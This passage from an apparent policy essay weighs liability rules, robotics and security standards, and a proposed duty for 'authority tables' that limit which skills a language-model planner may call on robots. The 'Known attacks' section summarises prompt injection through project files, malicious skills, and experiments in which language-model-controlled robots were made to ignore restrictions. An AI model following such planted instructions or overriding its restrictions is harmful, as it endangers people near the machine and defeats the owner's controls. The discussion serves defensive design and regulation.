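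The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on existing standards until the new ones appear. To limit their liability, they must also consider the current state of science and technology. Several published experiments show models breaking rules in their prompts, so a manufacturer that restricts a planner only with such a rule could find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the planner breaking it.

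### Who pays for the harm

Under the new European product liability rules, a manufacturer that was not careless can still be liable for harm from a defective product. The rules cover software, including updates that remain under the manufacturer's control. A default authority table that comes with a robot would presumably be part of the product. If the default let any nurse open the robot's compartment and a patient came to harm, the patient could argue that the robot was defective.

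When the hospital writes a row itself, a claim against it would usually depend on national law and on whether it took reasonable care, because it uses the robot rather than selling it. In the case of the cancelled prescription, the manufacturer would say that the hospital knew its own prescribing rules, and the hospital would say that the integrator should have asked about them. A signed record of who approved each row would show who had the chance to notice the gap, but it would not settle the dispute.

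The log is also useful evidence for both sides. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A manufacturer that cannot produce the version of the table in force at 14:20 will struggle to defend its design.

Liability does little about violations that cause no injury or damage. If the robot takes medicine to Station 103 and somebody carries it back, normally nobody has a claim. A recording made in a private office might break privacy law, but the robot's movement would still not be a machinery accident.

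### What the technical standards ask for

Three families of international standards are relevant to these machines. None was designed around language-model planners, so none explicitly requires a record of which skills a planner may call, but one requires something quite similar.

| Standard | Main subject | Closest match to an authority table |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Safety of industrial robots and the cells they work in | Limits on speed, space and force, and control over who can change the operating mode |
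| IEC 61508 | Reliability of electronic systems that perform safety functions | A specification of each safety function and how reliable it must be |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Permissions for each user, which the system must be able to enforce |

ISO 10218 is about protecting people from robots. An integrator assesses the hazards of the whole installation and adds protection such as guards, stops and speed limits. A robot that moves at a safe speed behind a fence can comply fully even if it places the wrong box on the conveyor.

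IEC 61508 limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level allows an average of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A designer might apply these limits to the program that stops the excavator's arm. They fit the permission check less well, because an unauthorised delivery is often not a dangerous failure as the standard defines it. Zhan and colleagues' tests of their gateway are not an assessment under IEC 61508, because the standard also covers how engineers specify, build and change the system.

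Under the *use control* requirements of IEC 62443, a system must be able to enforce the permissions given to its human users and, at higher security levels, those given to programs and devices. A planner is a program, so an assessor could reasonably ask what it may do and how the system enforces the limit. An authority table would be a good answer, but a coarser one, such as "the planner may send commands to the robot", might also pass. The requirement to enforce permissions does not by itself call for a condition as specific as "only at Station 101, once, to a nurse on duty".

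This suggests that a designer should use the table as part of the evidence for IEC 62443 and keep the safety functions under the other two standards.

### Known attacks and missing incident reports

Zhan and colleagues sort attacks on agents by whether the attacker compromised the running model or a skill, and by whether the harm was to software or to something physical. They cite public reports for three of the four combinations. For harm to software, these include malicious skills in public collections and a flaw in Claude Code, a programming agent, that let attackers steal access tokens through project files. For physical systems, they cite experiments in which researchers got robots controlled by language models to ignore their restrictions, with success rates of up to 100%.

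The fourth combination is a compromised or misused skill that causes physical harm, which Zhan and colleagues treat as not yet publicly disclosed. The danger is therefore an inference from two separate findings, that people distribute harmful skills and that a misled model can make a robot move.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Language models still seem to control few machines in critical infrastructure, judging by the agencies' description. A company might also record an unauthorised movement as a software fault, or not notice it. The planned duty to report serious incidents with AI in machinery may not apply until August 2028, and even then it would probably not cover most violations, because a harmless trip to the wrong station is not a serious incident.

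Smaller reports would be more useful for improving tables. A hospital could count refused requests, executed violations and false denials per thousand missions and share the figures with the manufacturer and other hospitals. A manufacturer that saw the same gap in ten hospitals could correct its default table for all of them.

### Whether an authority table should be compulsory

Those who oppose a new rule can argue that existing law already covers the serious harms. A manufacturer has to assess a machine's risks before selling it, including foreseeable misuse. It is by now foreseeable that a planner might obey instructions on a printed notice, and an injured person can seek compensation. Manufacturers already face overlapping laws and standards that arrive late. Most of the research on authority tables is less than two years old and relies on simulations, so a detailed rule might lock in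 a poor design. Requiring a table could also add paperwork without protecting anyone, because a table with one row that permits everything would meet the requirement.

The main counterargument is that machine law concerns hazards, and many violations endanger no one nearby. For example, a lock that opens for a stranger is still working perfectly as a machine. A manufacturer also cannot decide at the factory who should have authority over a device, because that depends on who lives in the house or works on the ward. A large company can address these matters by contract, but a tenant whose landlord installs the lock may have no contract with anyone who wrote its rules.

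I would put the balance in favour of a limited duty.

 

The manufacturer would have to list every skill with its physical effects and provide a way to enforce the owner's rules outside the model. The site operator would have to name the person who approves the table and the person who can withdraw a permission. Designers could still choose the policy language and the kind of gateway. These requirements would have given one named person the job of asking the pharmacist what could change while the robot was on its way, although they would not have supplied the missing condition about the cancelled prescription.
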